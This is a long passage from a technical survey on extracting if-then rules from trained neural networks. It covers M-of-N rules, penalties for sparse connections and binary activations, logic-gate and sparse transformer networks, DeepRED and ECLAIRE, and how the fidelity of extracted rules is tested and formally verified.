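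The new rules had at most six conditions and were fairly stable. A typical set had four rules with 20 conditions in total, 14 of which also appeared in at least six of the other nine rounds of cross-validation. One rule tested for C, A and G just before the junction, matching the start of the textbook pattern in the original rules. Rules like this added to the evidence from the original rules but weren't sufficient to identify a junction.

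Comparing the added units with those that came from rules shows how much the starting rules contributed. Activations of the units that came from rules almost always ended up near 0 or 1, whereas Towell and colleagues occasionally had to steepen the activation function of the added units during training. The added units also had no meaningful names, so the extracted rules refer to them by the stretch of DNA they cover.

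### The limits that Towell and Shavlik acknowledged

In 1993, Towell and Shavlik wrote that the M-of-N method requires a knowledge-based network. They hoped that other training methods, such as soft weight-sharing, which pulls weights into clusters without using any starting rules, might remove this restriction. They also wanted the program to flag units whose meanings had changed a lot, so that a person could review those rules. They noted that adding units for missing concepts brings back many of the difficulties of extracting rules from a network that had no starting rules.

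They were also cautious about generalising from their tests. DNA problems may suit M-of-N rules unusually well, and both sets of starting rules were too strict, the kind of error KBANN seemed to handle best. KBANN also requires an approximately correct set of rules to start from, which excludes many of the problems people use neural networks for, such as recognising images, where nobody can write down good rules.

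## Training for sparse connections and binary activations

When nobody can supply starting rules, training has to produce a suitable network by itself. One way is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

cost = error on the examples + λ × penalty

The penalty measures a property that makes rules hard to extract, such as variation in the weights or activations that fall between the two binary values. The number λ sets the penalty's importance relative to the error, so a large λ may make the network easier to convert but less accurate. Other methods build the network from parts that can have only a few connections or take only binary values.

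### Pulling the weights into groups

M-of-N rules stay short when a unit's weights fall into a few groups, but nothing in ordinary backpropagation pushes weights into groups. The simplest penalty, weight decay, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. It shrinks unneeded connections, but it also shrinks useful weights and does nothing to make them equal. In *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, Nowlan and Hinton proposed soft weight-sharing, which pulls the weights towards several centres and learns the positions of those centres during training.

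The method treats the weights as if they came from a mixture of bell curves. Each curve j has a centre μⱼ, a width σⱼ and a share πⱼ of the weights. If pⱼ(w) is the height of curve j at the value w, the penalty for a weight w is

−log(π₁p₁(w) + π₂p₂(w) + …)

A weight near the centre of a narrow curve therefore costs little, while one stranded between curves costs more. Each curve's responsibility for the weight is its portion of the combined height:

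rⱼ = πⱼpⱼ(w) / (π₁p₁(w) + π₂p₂(w) + …)

Working out the slope of the penalty shows that curve j pulls the weight towards its centre with a force of

rⱼ × (μⱼ − w) / σⱼ²

Suppose two curves have equal shares and a width of 1, with centres at 0 and 4. The second curve has a responsibility of 0.98 for a weight of 3, and the combined pull on that weight is 0.93 towards 4. A weight of 2 is halfway between the centres, so the two pulls cancel and only the error on the examples can move it. If both curves narrow to a width of 0.5, the pull on the weight of 3 rises to 4.

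Training adjusts the centres, widths and shares along with the weights. When a curve's weights are already close together, a narrower curve fits them better and pulls them together more strongly. The curves start wide so that each weight at first belongs partly to several groups, and the task can influence which one it joins.

Nowlan and Hinton tested the method on a network that had to tell whether a ten-bit pattern had shifted one place left or right. They gave it 100 training examples, less than 5% of the possible patterns, and repeated each test from ten sets of starting weights.

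| Training method | Correct on new examples |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation alone | 67.3% |
| Backpropagation, stopped early | 83.5% |
| Weight elimination, which shrinks small weights but largely spares big ones | 89.8% |
| Soft weight-sharing with 5 curves | 95.6% |
| Soft weight-sharing with 10 curves | 97.1% |

For rule extraction, the final weights matter more than the accuracy. In a typical solution to this task, the weights formed five distinct clusters, and no significant cluster was centred on zero. Training had produced a small number of distinct weights but not sparse connections, a combination that M-of-N rules can handle.

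Soft weight-sharing grouped the weights differently on a second task, predicting the number of sunspots in a year from earlier years. The mixture ended up close to two curves centred on zero, one narrow and one broad. A broad curve hardly pulls on the weights, so the larger ones could remain different from one another, and the rules would need many numbers. Soft weight-sharing seems to find useful groups when the task has repeated structure, as the shift task does. It puts no direct pressure on the activations, which can stay graded instead of becoming binary.

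#### M-of-N without starting rules

Until 1993, the M-of-N method had worked only on knowledge-based networks. *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1993) applied it to networks trained with soft weight-sharing. The extracted rules were more accurate on new examples than C4.5's rules, and Craven and Shavlik described them as "reasonably comprehensible". Deleting some conditions from the extracted rules made them easier to read and more accurate on new examples.

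This is good evidence that the M-of-N method can produce a competitive classifier without an expert's rules. But the comparison with C4.5 measures accuracy, not fidelity, and the hidden units have no names from an existing rule set.

### Putting rules back into the network

Rule extraction usually happens once, after training, so the network cannot adapt to any errors that extraction introduces. *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing* (McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, 1991) presents RuleNet, a system for manipulating strings of symbols. RuleNet extracts rules at several points during training, puts them back into the network and continues training from there. McMillan and colleagues called this process iterative projection.

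The rules have a condition and an action, and the conditions refer to categories of symbols that the network has discovered for itself. McMillan and colleagues reported that RuleNet learned and generalised better than the other neural networks they compared it with, so repeatedly returning to explicit rules didn't hurt performance on this task. The task was a favourable one, because formal string manipulation has a correct set of rules to find.

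### Spreading out the hidden activations

A penalty can also act on the activations. Huynh, in *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, rewarded networks for giving different examples very different hidden activations. If a hidden unit has the activation aₚ on example p, its penalty is

−½ × the sum of (aₚ − a_q)² over all pairs of examples p and q

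Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by moving the activations apart. They can't go below 0 or above 1, so they tend to collect at those two values.

The sum over pairs depends only on the unit's variance, so training only needs to track the unit's average activation instead of comparing every pair, which would be slow. Training raises activations above the average and lowers those below it.

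The penalty is lowest when a unit is at 1 for half the examples and at 0 for the other half, which is a stricter requirement than being binary. A unit that is at 1 on 1% of examples and at 0 on the rest is binary, but its variance is only 0.0099. A unit whose activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.083, so it gets a lower penalty even though it isn't binary. The penalty could therefore discourage units that detect something rare.

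Huynh trained networks with and without the penalty, clustered their hidden activations and used C4.5 to write rules from the clusters. The table gives averages over 100 runs. The connections are those between the inputs and the hidden units that remained after pruning.

| Dataset | Rules without → with penalty | Rule accuracy | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveforms | 70 → 42 | 85.2% → 85.5% | 53 → 55 of 86 |
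| Yeast proteins | 91 → 75 | 51.9% → 52.0% | 17 → 18 of 27 |
| Nursery admissions | 192 → 137 | 87.9% → 87.5% | 43 → 45 of 78 |
| Splice junctions | 567 → 268 | 92.0% → 90.4% | 240 → 441 of 482 |

The penalty reduced the number of rules by 17% to 53% with little loss of accuracy. But in all four cases, the network kept more connections, and on splice junctions, where the number of rules fell most, it kept nearly twice as many. There may therefore be a trade-off between more extreme activations and sparser connections.

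The results also leave out a fifth dataset, on classifying parts of images, where accuracy fell when Huynh made the penalty large enough to reduce the number of rules. On the other four, the rule sets are still long, and Huynh acknowledged that the method did not do as well as C4.5. On the waveform and yeast data, each rule can also contain inequalities with weighted sums of inputs, so the number of rules understates how hard they are to read.

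### Testing both conditions on known functions

In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) trained networks on logical functions they had chosen, because nobody knows what rules a network trained on real data should contain. They then retrained the networks to have fewer connections, or both fewer connections and more extreme activations, and checked whether this made the functions easier to recover.

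The experiments used 20 functions with six to 14 inputs. Nineteen were random combinations of "and", "or" and "not", and the other was parity, which is true when an odd number of its eight inputs are true. Each network had three hidden layers, with activations between −1 and 1. For functions with eight inputs, the layers had 16, 9 and 2 units. Training used every possible input and continued until the network made no mistakes, so wherever the extracted rules were wrong, they also disagreed with the network.

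#### How the retraining worked

The program made the network sparse by removing one connection at a time and retraining, allowing accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point from its original level. It tried removing each connection only once, starting with those whose two units had lost the fewest other connections in the same layer of weights. This order spread the deletions across the network and made it less likely that one unit would keep most of its inputs.

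To make the activations extreme, which González and colleagues called polarisation, the program added a penalty based on m, the average size of a unit's activation, ignoring its sign:

0.99 × log(0.99 / m) + 0.01 × log(0.01 / (1 − m))

The penalty is 0 when m is 0.99, 0.07 when it is 0.9 and 0.64 when it is 0.5. The sign doesn't matter, so a unit can be on as rarely as the task requires, unlike under Huynh's penalty. The program gradually increased the importance of the penalty until accuracy fell or the activations were extreme enough. If accuracy fell, it went back to the last acceptable version.

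González and colleagues compared three versions of each network: the original, one that was only pruned, and one that was polarised and then pruned with the polarisation penalty still in place. They extracted rules with DeepRED, a program that grows decision trees to predict each layer's activations from those of the layer before. It then turns the trees into rules and substitutes each layer's rules into the next layer's. In one set of tests, DeepRED could split a unit's activation range at any number of points, while in the other it could split the range only once, at 0.

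#### What each change did

Pruning alone removed a large share of the connections, but the activations of the remaining units spread over more of the range between −1 and 1. Polarisation followed by pruning produced activations much closer to −1 or 1, but far fewer connections could be removed. Huynh's results show the same trade-off, although the two penalties work differently.

Both kinds of retraining made the rules between layers simpler. In one example, the function is true in two cases:

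- x1, x3 and x5 are true
- x2 is true, and x0, x3, x4 and x5 are false

The rules from the original network contain 43 conditions across all layers, while those from the polarised and pruned network contain 16. Both sets give exactly the right function when written in terms of the inputs. The original network has no simple unit for x5, so its rules recover that condition by combining two units, one whose rule has four alternatives and another whose rule has five. In the retrained network, one unit is on or off according to x5 alone, and another represents "x1 and x3".

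Even this network is not fully binary. In one unit of the second hidden layer, an activation at or below −0.99 indicates the first case, one above 0.88 indicates the second, and anything in between indicates neither. A single threshold cannot separate these three levels.

The next table summarises how well the final rules reproduced the functions when DeepRED had all the data.

| Network | Any cuts | One cut at 0 |
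|---|---|---|
| Original | Basis for comparison | No significant loss |
| Pruned | No substantial change | Clear loss of accuracy |
| Polarised and pruned | No substantial change | No significant loss |

González and colleagues suggested that pruning concentrates the network's logic in fewer units, which then need more levels to express it. This would explain why sparse connections alone can make binary rules worse. Polarisation prevented this damage, but the original networks also did reasonably well with one cut, so the results show that polarisation is valuable when combined with pruning, not that ordinary networks always need it.

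#### Extracting rules from fewer examples

Sparse connections helped most when DeepRED had only a small share of the possible inputs to work from. González and colleagues compared its rules with those that C4.5 learned from the same inputs and answers without access to a network's internals, and tested both sets of rules on the remaining inputs.

When DeepRED had 25% of the data, the rules from the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5's on 16 of 20 functions. The rules from the polarised and pruned networks were more accurate on 14 of 19, and on 16 of 19 when DeepRED could make only one cut per unit. The rules from the original networks were not significantly better than C4.5's. Pruned networks gave better rules than the original networks on 16 of 19 functions. When DeepRED had 75% or 90% of the data, the differences were no longer significant.

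This is the clearest evidence that sparse connections make a network's intermediate concepts more useful for extracting rules. But the comparison with C4.5 is uneven. The networks had learned from every possible input before the program extracted any rules, so their hidden activations could carry information about inputs that C4.5 never saw.

#### Parity and other limits

On parity, no version produced rules that did better than chance on new inputs. Earlier researchers had built a sparse parity network by hand, and DeepRED had recovered its intermediate steps exactly. Such a network can compute the exclusive-or of pairs of inputs, then combine the results in the same way. Training and pruning reduced the number of connections but didn't find this arrangement. Pruning can therefore make a network sparse without producing useful intermediate concepts.

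The experiment doesn't fully separate the two conditions either, because González and colleagues never tested polarisation without pruning. Some extractions also failed for three of the functions, because they exceeded the limits of 24 hours and 5,000 megabytes or because no rules could be built with one cut per unit. Most importantly, the networks were trained on every possible input, so the experiment can't show whether retraining makes the network itself worse on new data.

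### Networks with binary parts

A designer can use step functions from the start instead of encouraging binary activations. Backpropagation needs a slope, which a step doesn't provide, so training usually uses the step to calculate the network's answer and the slope of a smoother function to adjust the weights. The rules then describe the same activations that the network uses, because nothing has to be rounded after training.

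Some networks have binary weights too. If every weight and activation is −1 or 1, each unit counts how many inputs match the signs of its weights. A unit with 256 inputs and a threshold of 0 is equivalent to the rule "at least 129 of these 256 conditions hold". Such a network converts exactly into M-of-N rules, one per unit, without any search. But a person can't do much with a list of 256 conditions, so binary values are of limited use without sparse connections.

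Contreras, Marini and colleagues (2022), in *A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization*, noted that binary networks save memory but may lose accuracy, particularly when both the weights and the activations are binary. Their program, DEXiRE, makes only the hidden activations binary. It then works in four steps:

1. Find which hidden units are typically active for each class.
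2. Write logical rules that connect those units from layer to layer.
3. Write rules that connect the inputs to the first hidden layer, and substitute each set of rules into the next.
4. Remove rules that are redundant, contradict themselves or apply to few training examples.

Ignoring units that don't help identify a class achieves some of the effect of pruning without retraining. On six datasets, Contreras and colleagues found that DEXiRE's accuracy and fidelity were consistent with those of ECLAIRE, another program for extracting rules from deep networks. In the best case, DEXiRE's rules had 74% fewer conditions. However, removing rules that rarely apply may delete the ones that explain unusual decisions.

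#### Learning a circuit of logic gates

Logic-gate networks have sparse connections and binary activations by design. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen and colleagues (2022) connected each unit to just two others, chosen at random before training. Two binary inputs have four combinations, so there are 16 possible functions of them, including "and", "or" and exclusive-or. Training selects which of the 16 functions each unit uses, instead of adjusting ordinary weights.

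To make this choice gradual, the method replaces each function with a formula that also works for values between 0 and 1. For inputs a and b, "and" becomes ab, "or" becomes a + b − ab, and exclusive-or becomes a + b − 2ab. During training, each unit outputs a weighted average of all 16 formulas. After training, the unit keeps only the function with the largest weight.

The final network is already a set of rules, so its fidelity is perfect. The problem arises just before, when the program replaces each mixture with a single function. Suppose a unit is 60% "and" and 40% "or". When one input is true and the other false, the unit outputs 0.4 during training but 0 once "and" replaces the mixture. Many such small changes can make the final network less accurate than the trained one.

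Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reported that almost half of such a network could remain unused. They added random noise to the choice of functions during training, which reduced the loss of accuracy at the final step by 98% and made training 4.5 times faster. This makes the method more practical, but it doesn't make the circuits small. In 2024, Petersen and colleagues had reached 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where ordinary networks can exceed 95%. Their circuit had 61 million gates, which is far too many rules for a person to follow as a whole, even though each one is trivial to read.

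### Transformers with few connections

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, normally have dense connections. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao et al., OpenAI, November 2025) describes small transformers trained with most of their weights set to zero. In the sparsest ones, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Training repeatedly kept the largest weights and set the others to zero, so the network learned to work with few connections from the beginning instead of having connections removed afterwards.

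Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they then searched for the smallest set of units that could still do each task with every other unit held at its average activation. These sets were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in words. One unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The model then predicts the matching mark.

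That description is close to a rule, but the method doesn't produce if-then rules automatically. Although sparse connections have made some of the model's steps traceable, its activations are still real numbers rather than binary, and people have to interpret each unit. The descriptions also cover only selected tasks.

Gao and colleagues estimated that the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Larger models gave a better balance between ability and simplicity, but it was still hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

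### Whether to build networks for extraction

People who want rules could build their networks with sparse connections and binary activations. Thrun anticipated this argument and objected that it leaves out most existing networks. He also warned that this approach would discourage distributed, graded representations, which researchers often credit for neural networks' ability to generalise.

These methods don't solve the problem of explaining existing networks. González and colleagues started from trained networks but retrained them before extracting rules, so the rules describe the retrained versions. Someone checking a network already in use would have to replace it with the retrained one or measure how often the two agree. Even if they gave the same answers, they might reach them in different ways. A new sparse transformer has the same limitation as an explanation of an older dense one,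 although Gao and colleagues reported early attempts to connect the two.

Thrun's concern about generalisation is harder to settle. On the shift task, soft weight-sharing raised accuracy on new examples by 30 percentage points over ordinary backpropagation, so simplifying a network can help it generalise. But the method constrains the weights and still allows a concept to be spread over many units, so the result doesn't show that networks can generalise without distributed representations.

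Huynh's penalty is a more direct test because it acts on the hidden activations. On four datasets, the accuracy of the extracted rules changed by between +0.3 and −1.6 percentage points, which many users would accept in exchange for a much shorter list of rules. On the fifth, accuracy fell so much that the method was ineffective. For Thrun's robot arm, a network with binary hidden units would have to be larger to avoid losing accuracy.

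Designing a network for rule extraction therefore looks most worthwhile when the task is small and close to logical, and when the designer can choose the network before anyone depends on it. For language models, the main drawback reported so far is the extra computation rather than an inability to learn the task. A hundredfold increase is manageable for a small model that researchers want to study, but it is a strong reason not to replace a large dense model with a sparse one.

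## Joining the unit rules and checking them against the network

Once every unit has its rules, a program can join them as a hierarchy, in which the conclusions of one layer are the conditions of the next. It can also unfold the hierarchy, replacing each mention of a hidden unit with that unit's conditions until only inputs remain. If the unit rules are exact, both versions describe the same function. *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* (2021) notes that intermediate concepts don't let rules express anything new, though they can make a description much shorter.

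### How unfolding multiplies the rules

Suppose a network has 27 binary inputs in nine groups of three. Nine units in the first layer each apply "2 of 3" to one group. Three units in the second layer each apply "2 of 3" to a different three of the first-layer units, and the output unit applies it to the three second-layer units. Written as a hierarchy, the network is 13 M-of-N rules, one per unit.

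A "2 of 3" unit has three conjunctive rules, one for each pair of its inputs. If each of those inputs is itself a unit with R unfolded rules, both members of a pair can be true in R × R ways. With three pairs, the number of rules for the next layer is

R_next = 3 × R²

An input counts as one rule, so the three layers have 3, 27 and 2,187 rules per unit. The number of conditions in each rule doubles from layer to layer, from two to four to eight, so the flat list for the output has 2,187 rules of eight conditions each. None is redundant, because the groups share no inputs. With a fourth layer, the hierarchy would have 40 rules and the flat list 14,348,907.

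More generally, if every unit has r conjunctive rules with c conditions each, then R_next = r × Rᶜ. Sparse connections keep r and c small, but R still grows very fast whenever c is at least 2.

### When a hierarchy is easier to read

The 13 rules are easier to understand than the 2,187 only if the reader knows what the hidden units stand for. In Towell and Shavlik's promoter network, a biologist can judge a rule that contains "minus35" without looking at how the network detects that region. But a reader learns almost nothing from a rule such as "if 2 of {h1, h2, h3}, then y" without looking up the rules for h1, h2 and h3, which contain nine more unnamed units. To understand the output, the reader has to unfold the rules in their head.

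The flat list is better for explaining a single decision. A program can pick out one rule that applies, and that rule's eight conditions are enough to justify the answer. Justifying the same answer from the hierarchy takes seven rules: one for the output, two for the layer below and four for the layer below that.

Most rule-learning programs also produce flat lists. According to *Learning Structured Declarative Rule Sets* (2020), none of the leading programs could learn a purely logical rule set with its own intermediate concepts. A trained network supplies candidates for such concepts, which is a reason to keep the hierarchy even if someone has to work out names for them afterwards.

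### How errors build up

Joining exact rules for binary units adds no errors. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* contrasts networks that are logical formulas by design with methods that approximate an ordinary network after training and so don't match it exactly. When the unit rules are approximate, each layer's rules take the outputs of the rules below as inputs, including the wrong ones. Unfolding the rules into a flat list copies these errors into it.

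For a rough estimate, suppose the final answer is right only when the rules for all 14 units are right, and each unit's rules are right on 95% of inputs. If the errors are independent, all 14 sets of rules are right on 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, of inputs.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. They may occur on the same difficult inputs, such as those that leave many units close to their thresholds. If all 14 units fail on the same 5% of inputs, only that 5% is affected, but if no two units ever fail on the same input, 70% of inputs are affected.

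The estimate also assumes that every error makes the final output wrong. In the "2 of 3" network, one wrong input changes a unit's output only if the other two inputs differ. Suppose all input combinations are equally common, and each unit's rule independently gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. The first layer's answers are then wrong on 5% of inputs, the second layer's on 11% and the final output on 19%. The final fidelity is 81%, even though all 13 rules are right at once on only 51% of inputs.

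### Testing each layer and testing the chain

Two ways of testing the joined rules can give very different results. The first gives each layer's rules the network's true activations from the layer below. The second gives the rules only the original inputs, so each layer has to rely on the output of the rules below it. In the example, the first test gives 95% for every layer, and the second gives 95%, 89% and 81% from the lowest layer up.

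Only the second test measures the fidelity of the finished rules, but the first helps find which layer's rules cause errors. Another way to find that layer is to start the chain from the true activations of the first hidden layer, then the second, and so on. If fidelity rises sharply when the chain skips a layer, that layer's rules are probably causing the errors.

Rules that a program has fitted to true activations can also fail in the chain when they receive a combination of inputs that never occurs in the network. For example, if h1 and h2 are never on together in the network, the rules above them may give an arbitrary answer when both are on. A mistake in a lower rule can then produce that combination, which the first test would never include.

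### DeepRED: one tree for each condition

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, observed that most work on rule extraction had dealt with networks that have only one hidden layer. Their program, which González and colleagues later used in their retraining experiments, extends an earlier method called CRED to deeper networks. Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, describes how it works:

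1. Run the training examples through the network and record every unit's activation.
2. For one class, use C4.5 to grow a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. Its branches give rules with conditions such as "h2 exceeds 0.5".
3. For each condition in those rules, grow another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds. If the same condition has come up before, reuse its tree.
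4. Continue down to the inputs.
5. Starting at the output, substitute each layer's rules into the next. After each substitution, delete contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

Zilke illustrates the last step with the rule "if h2 exceeds 0.5 and h1 is at most 0.6, then class 1". The first condition holds in three cases: when the input i0 exceeds 0.5, when i0 is at most 0.5 and i1 is a, and when i0 is at most 0.5 and i1 is b. The second condition holds when i0 is at most 0.4. Combining them gives three rules, but the first can be deleted because i0 can't be both above 0.5 and at most 0.4. In the other two, "at most 0.5" is redundant. This leaves "if i0 is at most 0.4 and i1 is a, then class 1" and the same rule with b in place of a.

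DeepRED ignores any hidden unit that no tree uses, which is a form of pruning. It can also prune inputs before it starts, disconnecting the least important ones until the network's accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as 5%.

#### What DeepRED could and couldn't extract

Zilke tested DeepRED on five networks with various settings, and allowed each run 24 hours and 10,000 megabytes of memory. Of 141 runs, 65 exceeded one of these limits. All the runs that exceeded the memory limit did so while substituting one layer's rules into another's, usually at the first substitution. Another run produced 275,104 rules but ran out of time while calculating their fidelity. In eight of 13 comparisons, DeepRED could finish only with pruned inputs.

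The best result was on parity with eight inputs, using a network that Zilke had built by hand from two-input exclusive-ors. DeepRED extracted rules from 150 of the 256 possible inputs, and these rules matched the network on all the others. C4.5, trained directly on the network's outputs for the same 150 inputs, did no better than chance. DeepRED succeeded because it needed only the four combinations of each exclusive-or's two inputs, which can come from different examples.

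The final list has 128 rules of eight conditions each, the fewest possible for parity without intermediate concepts. Exclusive-or has two rules with two conditions each, so replacing each condition with R rules gives 2 × R² rules. Over three levels, the count grows from 2 to 8 to 128. The network needs only seven exclusive-ors, but DeepRED discards these intermediate steps after finding them. Zilke considered marking them with brackets in the final rules, but expected this to make the rules longer because some redundant conditions would have to stay.

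On networks that had learned from data, the results were mixed. On one artificial task, DeepRED reached a fidelity of about 93% with four rules and 12 conditions, while C4.5 needed 265 conditions for about 92%. On a second artificial task, which suits decision trees, C4.5 was clearly better. On a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from other digits, both reached about 94% fidelity, but C4.5 used eight conditions and DeepRED used 120,426.

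DeepRED had an advantage when the network's intermediate steps were simpler than the relation between its inputs and outputs. When a few input conditions already predicted most of the answers, going through the hidden layers only made the rules longer.

### ECLAIRE: avoiding the chain

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, presented a method called ECLAIRE that avoids substituting one layer into the next. It works in three steps:

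1. For each hidden layer separately, learn rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations.
2. For each of these rules, learn from the inputs when all its conditions hold together.
3. Collect the resulting rules from all the layers and decide by majority vote.

If a rule has two conditions and DeepRED finds ten rules for each, it may have to combine them in 100 ways. ECLAIRE learns one set of rules for both conditions together. It also makes only two approximations between the inputs and the answer, no matter how many layers the network has.

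The table compares average fidelity on held-out data, with the average number of rules in brackets. The DeepRED version uses C5.0, the successor to C4.5. The last column gives results for C5.0 trained only on the inputs and the network's outputs.

| Task | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | C5.0 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, with eight irrelevant inputs | 88.1% (9,150) | 91.4% (87) | 53.0% (1) |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 92.3% (4,141) | 94.7% (48) | 93.0% (22) |
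| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (30) | 89.3% (13) |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 81.0% (5,143) | 87.4% (396) | 85.4% (58) |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 86.4% (263) | 94.6% (1,485) | 94.1% (151) |
| Letters, 26 classes | 4.1% (16,203) | 55.7% (1,219) | 60.3% (468) |

DeepRED's fidelity on the last three tasks was low partly because it had a six-hour limit and could finish in time only with very coarse trees. The number of rules it produced also varied enormously. On exclusive-or, the standard deviation was about 16,000, larger than the average. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blamed the substitution step. Decision trees change easily with the training examples, and substitution multiplies the differences. In the "2 of 3" network, for instance, four conjunctive rules per unit instead of three would increase the total from 2,187 to 16,384.

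ECLAIRE was at least as faithful as DeepRED on every task. Its advantage over C5.0 alone was large only on exclusive-or. On four other tasks it gained between 0.1 and 2 percentage points but used more than twice as many rules, and it did worse on letters.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues classed ECLAIRE as decompositional because it uses the hidden activations. But it doesn't give each unit a rule or show how one layer leads to the next, so it isn't unit-by-unit compilation. It limits accumulated errors by dropping the structure that the original methods were designed to preserve.

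### Testing the finished rules

To learn how well the rules describe a network, people should measure fidelity on examples used neither to train the network nor to extract the rules. Towell and Shavlik's figures of 99% and 93% came from training examples, so they may be too high. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts rules from language models fine-tuned to classify text. Its rules used at most 16 variables from a single layer and had a held-out fidelity of 83% to 89% on three tasks.

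Measuring fidelity requires only unlabelled examples. If the rules and the network agree on 3,000 random examples, we can be about 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.1% of such examples. This is only weak evidence about inputs from a different source.

Similar accuracy is not enough to show high fidelity. *xDNN(ASP)* treats a small gap in accuracy as a sign that the rules mirror the network. In one test, the network was 96.3% accurate and the rules 94%. The two would agree on 97.7% of examples if the rules repeated all the network's mistakes and added some of their own, but on only 90.3% if they made entirely different mistakes.

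High fidelity can also be too easy to achieve. In the tumour-type task, 91.3% of examples belong to one class, so always predicting that class would be more accurate than any extracted rule set. A fidelity of 89% therefore means little without separate figures for each class.

Methods can be compared fairly only on the same network. *Bern2Edge* (2026) reports a fidelity of 91.8% on the MAGIC task, compared with ECLAIRE's 87.4% in the table. But Bern2Edge's rules describe a network with special activation functions, and that network may be easier to describe.

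#### Mistakes and missing rules

Checking whether the rules reproduce the network's mistakes requires a separate test with correct answers. On Zilke's letter-recognition network, the rules' fidelity was about three percentage points higher than their accuracy. With two classes, this gap can't exceed the network's error rate, which was 2.7%. The rules therefore appear to have reproduced nearly all of the network's mistakes, whereas Towell and Shavlik's rules failed to reproduce most network mistakes.

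The letter test set had only 438 examples, however, so the network made only about 12 mistakes. With so few mistakes, an observed agreement of 50% would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Studying an accurate network's errors therefore requires a very large test set.

It also helps to look for behaviour that is missing from the rules. On Zilke's first artificial task, three known rules decided the class, and the network was 99.4% accurate. DeepRED's four rules approximated the first two known rules but left out the third, which compared three of the inputs with one another. Their fidelity was still 93%, so that score alone did not show that a whole rule was missing.

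*CORTEX* (2025) also measures completeness and robustness. Completeness, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues define it, is the share of inputs that at least one rule covers. If completeness isn't reported, a default answer for uncovered inputs can hide large gaps in the rules.

None of these measures shows whether the rules produce their outputs in the same way as the network. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls this internal fidelity and says it is notably hard to assess. One indirect method is to check whether the inputs have the same order of importance in the rules as in the original model. For a hierarchy of unit rules, the layer-by-layer test is more direct, because each rule describes a particular unit.

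### Proving that a rule holds

Tests on examples can find a disagreement but can't rule one out. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied how hard it is to prove that a rule holds for every possible input. He considered four types of rules:

- Propositional rules have conditions on single inputs, such as "x1 is between 1 and 2".
- Oblique rules can also have conditions on weighted sums of inputs.
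- M-of-N rules count how many of these conditions hold.
- Monotonicity rules describe how the output changes, for example "if x1 increases, the output does not decrease".

He asked whether such a rule holds for a given network, which either uses ReLUs or is "Boolean", meaning that its units are step functions and its weights and thresholds are all −1, 0 or 1. He also asked, without reference to a particular network, whether a set of rules is consistent and whether it is exhaustive. A set is consistent if some network could satisfy all its rules, and exhaustive if it leaves at most one possible output for every input.

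| Question | Propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules | Monotonicity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule hold for this ReLU network? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Does the rule hold for this Boolean network? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Is the set consistent for ReLU networks? | co-NP-hard | always |
| Is the set exhaustive? | co-NP-hard | never |

For a co-NP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to verify, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that none exists. The last two answers for monotonicity rules are trivial because a network with any constant output obeys all of them.

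A program can check a ReLU network without trying its infinitely many possible inputs one by one. Once the program fixes which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The program can then search for a counterexample quickly by solving a set of linear inequalities. The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns, which can reach about a million with 20 ReLUs.

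Checking is hard even when the rule is simple. For ReLU networks, Wurm's proof uses only the rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1", so the difficulty comes entirely from the network. Checking is also hard when the layers are small. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that for ReLU networks with one input and at most four units per layer, deciding whether the output is ever 0 for an input between 0 and 1 is NP-complete. These are worst-case results, so many actual networks may be easier to check. But *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites work by Soltanalian in which exact checking is still hard after small random changes to every weight.

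Wurm also proved that if a consistent set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules is exhaustive for a ReLU network, the network's output must be constant. If the output varies, a slightly different network would satisfy the same rules in some region. This limit applies to the exact numerical output, but rules can still determine which class a network chooses. NN2Rules avoids the limit by attaching formulas to its rules.

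Thrun had already built a method around proving rules by propagating intervals through the network, but Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules.

#### Checking one unit at a time

A hierarchy is much easier to verify than a flat list if all the activations are binary, because a program can check each unit separately. For an M-of-N rule, the program can use Liu and colleagues' test, which compares sums of the smallest and largest weights with the threshold. If the rule leaves out some of the unit's inputs, the program must also add their weights to the sum of the largest weights.

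If every unit passes, the whole hierarchy matches the network on every input, and the program has computed only two sums per unit. It is still hard to work out what the hierarchy implies about the inputs, such as whether any combination of them can produce a particular answer.

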